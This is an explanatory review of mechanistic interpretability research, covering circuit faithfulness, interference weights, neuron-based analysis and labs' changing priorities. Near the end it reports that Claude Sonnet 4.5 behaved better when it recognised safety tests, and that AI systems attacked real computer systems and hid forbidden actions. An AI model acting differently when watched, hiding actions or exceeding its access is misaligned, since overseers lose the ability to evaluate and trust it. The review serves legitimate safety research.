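Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores every connection for each prompt, then clusters prompts with similar scores. It separated unrelated tasks completely. For the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant, it mostly separated the variants, and four of those pairs gave circuits that clearly specialized in one variant or the other. For the other pairs, its clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

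### Heads that look right

Researchers sometimes identify a circuit by looking for attention heads with the expected pattern. In the "Mary" task, for example, a head at the end of the sentence that attends to "Mary" seems a good candidate for copying the name into the answer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

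| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Top five that attend to "Mary" | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Top five that attend to "John" | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to "Mary" slightly improved accuracy. Xu's explanation is that earlier layers have already computed the answer, which causes these heads to attend to "Mary".

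The effect was larger on a task that asks which of two people lives in which city. Pythia's accuracy rose from 49% to 86% when Xu removed the five heads that seemed to look up the city. Four of them mainly attend to the first token of any text and apparently interfered with the answer. After Xu excluded heads of this kind, the next five heads did support the task. The same correction failed in OLMo, where the task depended heavily on heads of this kind.

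Attention patterns are still useful clues. On sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", removing the five Pythia heads that attended most to the starting year lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers had no effect. The comparison with random heads is essential. In OLMo, removing five heads that seemed to continue sequences such as days of the week lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the first layer also lowered it by 58.

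Xu tested four tasks in three models and reports that no two of the twelve task-model combinations had the same main group of attention heads with a similar effect. This somewhat overstates the variety, because heads that attend to the previous token were the main group in five of the twelve.

The method of comparison can also make circuits look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean. They compared a circuit from an ordinary model with one from a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The two circuits seemed to share most of their top ten attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in the same fixed order for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between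 groups of connections was low even in the original comparison.

### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar check. Researchers should run the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

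p = (1 + number of random networks that score as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, none of which does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies the test to simple classifiers that read information from a model's activity. A classifier trained on any layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 random copies of BERT. The words in a review reveal a lot about its tone, and some of that information remains after random processing.

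Researchers can apply the same test to a circuit's faithfulness, and most versions take little compute because they don't require new training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a comparison with a fully random network as easy to pass. It also suggests harder comparisons, such as randomizing only one part of the network or using a partly trained version. But researchers can't use any of these comparisons to choose between two circuits that both work in the trained model.

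### Claims that survive

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help choose between them. Richer interventions can sometimes distinguish circuits that produce the same outputs.

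Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the full network output 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Here it's obvious which interventions to try. In a large model, the backup routes may be active only on some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

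The result of an intervention still holds if several circuits can produce the same behaviour. Swapping Texas for California made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", even if other circuits could also produce "Austin". Similarly, a circuit that works alone shows that its connections are sufficient under the chosen ablation. Chen and colleagues accept that the circuits they found are meaningful and affect the model's behaviour. They reject only the claim that any one of them is the mechanism for the task.

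Sheng and Fu found components that matter for combining logical rules, even if they are not the only ones that do. Some of their proofs needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" when nothing is known about r. In the sparse model, the circuit for combined proofs contained components that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these components made the model worse at combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs.

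Different circuits may also carry out the same algorithm. Sheng and Fu cite earlier work in which algorithms persisted through training while the heads that implemented them changed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares circuits through simpler representations of what they compute, instead of matching their components. This approach would make many of the differences between GPT-2's circuits less important, but it would not resolve the XOR case, where the algorithms themselves differed.

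Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each one helps researchers predict and control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions. But two explanations of a network that agree on every prompt tested so far may disagree about a new prompt or intervention, which researchers can then run to rule out at least one of them. When researchers have not found such a test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

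## From single prompts to a general account

Even if researchers agreed on how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", their explanation would cover only one sentence. A general account would also have to cover sentences that nobody has traced.

A general account must hold across inputs and specify which mechanism a model uses in which circumstances. Exoo and colleagues came close to meeting the first requirement for one operation by checking their small network's addition step on every possible pair of numbers. For lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula partly meets the second by describing how much Gemma-2-2b relies on each of three ways of finding an item. For two-step facts, the best predictor Khandelwal and Pavlick found explains only about half of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate value is.

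The hardest requirement is to predict success or failure on a task nobody has tried. Zhang and colleagues could do this for their small network because they knew which facts its training had required as second steps. For a model trained on ordinary text, a researcher would have to examine the weights to see whether the later layers store a fact in a usable form.

### Reading a network like a program

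The activity in an attribution graph changes from prompt to prompt, but the weights that connect its features stay the same, just as a program's source code is the same for every input. An explanation based only on the weights would therefore apply to every prompt.

The difficulty is that components communicate through the residual stream, which they all share. If one component adds the vector w and a later one reads along the direction r, the strength of the connection between them is the dot product of the two vectors:

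virtual weight = r · w

The connection between two features is zero only if their vectors are at right angles. For example, three features spread evenly over two dimensions each have a connection of −0.5 to the other two, even if nothing in the training data relates them. Researchers call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic showed such weights in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has almost 17 million direct connections from input tokens to possible next tokens, but these all derive from about 2 million parameters, because every token passes through a 256-dimensional residual stream. Training therefore can't set each connection separately.

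For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in a title written in capitals. Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model has three routes to its output: directly from the current token and its position, through attention, and through the MLP. Each gives its highest score to a different wrong token ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). The model predicts "E" because only "E" scores fairly high on all three.

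Someone who read the weights like source code would conclude that the model has learned to continue "IN" with "utions". Attribution graphs are less affected by such connections because they include only features active on the prompt. Turner and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the original reason for studying one prompt at a time.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To separate useful connections from interference, the researchers measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight:

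effectiveness = ½ × average of Var(a)

Here, a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance counts each token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If a weight adds w to the score of just one token, which has probability p, the variance is w² × p × (1 − p). Suppose one weight adds 4 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.2. Their effectiveness, which is half the variance, is about 0.000008 and 0.08, so the second weight is 10,000 times as effective.

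A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, when the researchers ablate the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. An earlier Anthropic study, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, supports this measure. In a small network trained to imitate a known circuit, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether the weight belonged to that circuit. But most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to measure a sample of 1,111 weights.

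The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from the same token. When the researchers ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

The size of a weight is sometimes informative. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text are helpful and, as one would expect, favour parts of Chinese characters. Effectiveness is an imperfect filter, because the most effective weights are helpful but the ones below them are a mix of helpful and harmful.

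Even useful weights can be hard to interpret one at a time. One feature is active mainly at line breaks in repeated blocks of code, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which seem unrelated to code. Other inputs that arrive through attention almost exactly cancel these, leaving a nearly constant value. The most important weights are negative ones from spaces and other blank characters. Attention supplies a similar signal at blank characters and line breaks in code, and the negative weights keep the feature inactive at the blank characters. To understand the feature, the researchers had to consider how several inputs combine on real text.

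### How many connections remain

Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a network simple enough to read. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training, but left around 100 million connections. When the researchers kept only 1% of all connections, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half were helpful on average.

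Many of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of them, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates treat each weight separately and could change if many were removed together.

The "utions" example is strong evidence that interference weights exist, because it involves only tokens, whose identity is never in doubt, and doesn't depend on the transcoder. The number of remaining connections is weaker evidence about what is possible, because it comes from one small model and some of the transcoder's features have several unrelated meanings. Turner and colleagues think the main problem is the choice of units. A network that needs millions of connections between individual tokens might need far fewer between groups, such as languages or parts of speech. They doubt that ranking the existing connections better would help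 much.

### Are neurons already readable?

Goodfire, the company that tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small, proposes using the network's own neurons as the units. Nick Cammarata set out this view in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026. Researchers had used transcoders and similar tools instead of neurons because of the evidence for superposition, most of which he thinks they misread.

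Part of his case comes from InceptionV1, an early image model in which he and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After he added architectural improvements developed later, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also argues that seemingly unrelated responses often develop from related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

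In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, counted separately because the two can have different jobs. He warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced what activates each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than their others.

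They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activity with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

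The simulation test is more informative because it checks whether a description captures what the rest of the model needs from the neuron. The 95% figure is less impressive, since random text is usually easy to tell apart from text about a particular subject. Neither test provides much information about weak activity.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of this case. It examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", which completes "John the Ripper" and names the Gospel's author. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a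 fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

Readable neurons can also be useful without a complete account of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

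### The sceptics' tests

The 2.9% result came from one model, so the research group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. They measured how many neurons each model must keep per token before its loss rises by 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

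| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Goodfire's lower figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if the researchers rank all the neurons together.

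The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert sees only the tokens sent to it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not tried this on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

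These results weaken the claim of sparsity but not the claim that individual neurons can be described, which inneratom-ai plans to test next. They also show that a circuit for one behaviour is far from an account of the whole model. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. Preserving nearly everything the largest Gemma 3 model predicts takes more than a thousand times as many neurons per token.

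In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but says interpretability was meant to help people anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that matter most for this purpose.

Good descriptions of neurons would not remove interference weights either, because neurons also interact through the residual stream. The connection between the tokens "IN" and "utions" is misleading even though both tokens are readable.

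### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

Their main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders, which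 are related to transcoders and which researchers had spent years developing.

Nanda and colleagues also list reasons near-complete reverse-engineering seems far off. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing. After an ablation, other components compensate for the missing one, so interventions don't give clean results. Modern systems also write long chains of thought, use tools and hold conversations, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. Models designed to be interpretable from the start remain too expensive at the frontier.

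These obstacles are evidence that the task is difficult, but some apply only to particular methods. The errors come from replacing the model with an imitation, so analyzing the model's own neurons avoids them. Self-repair makes single ablations unreliable, though researchers can ablate several components together. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. They argue that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical problems, partly because the group wants results within about ten years. In a summary of interviews from July 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says Nanda hopes to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and fill the gaps with other methods.

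Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

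Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. He also points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. These arguments are about urgency and would apply even if full decomposition were certain to succeed in twenty years.

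### The case for continuing

Critics of the practical approach doubt that researchers can judge fundamental work by its expected uses. One commenter on DeepMind's post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risk should generally prefer them. Both arguments apply whether or not a general account of language models is possible.

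*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that, under the practical approach, research on a model's internals competes on the same measures as methods that use only its outputs and need fewer resources. The work that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

Cammarata goes further and expects researchers to make rapid progress by studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's research.

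Eberle and colleagues propose looking for algorithms instead of labelling every part of a network. They want systematic research into which basic operations models learn and how models combine them, and they still wanted this after failing to find a textbook search algorithm in Llama. Such research could explain how models solve a whole class of tasks without a complete map of the network. However, researchers would first have to decide what counts as one algorithm or one circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that this question is the main source of confusion, and suggests looking for parts of a network that training preserves or removes together.

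One behaviour can have many valid circuits, which is a more basic problem because there may be no single correct description to find. But a general account doesn't have to be the only valid one to predict what a model will do.

The two sides could also use prediction as a common test. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to validate ambitious work on concrete tasks, and they count making a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour as one. For example, researchers could use a model's weights to predict which of a hundred new two-step questions it will fail despite knowing both facts, before asking it any of them. The predictions would have to be better than those from a simple record of which kinds of question the model had failed before to show that the account adds something.
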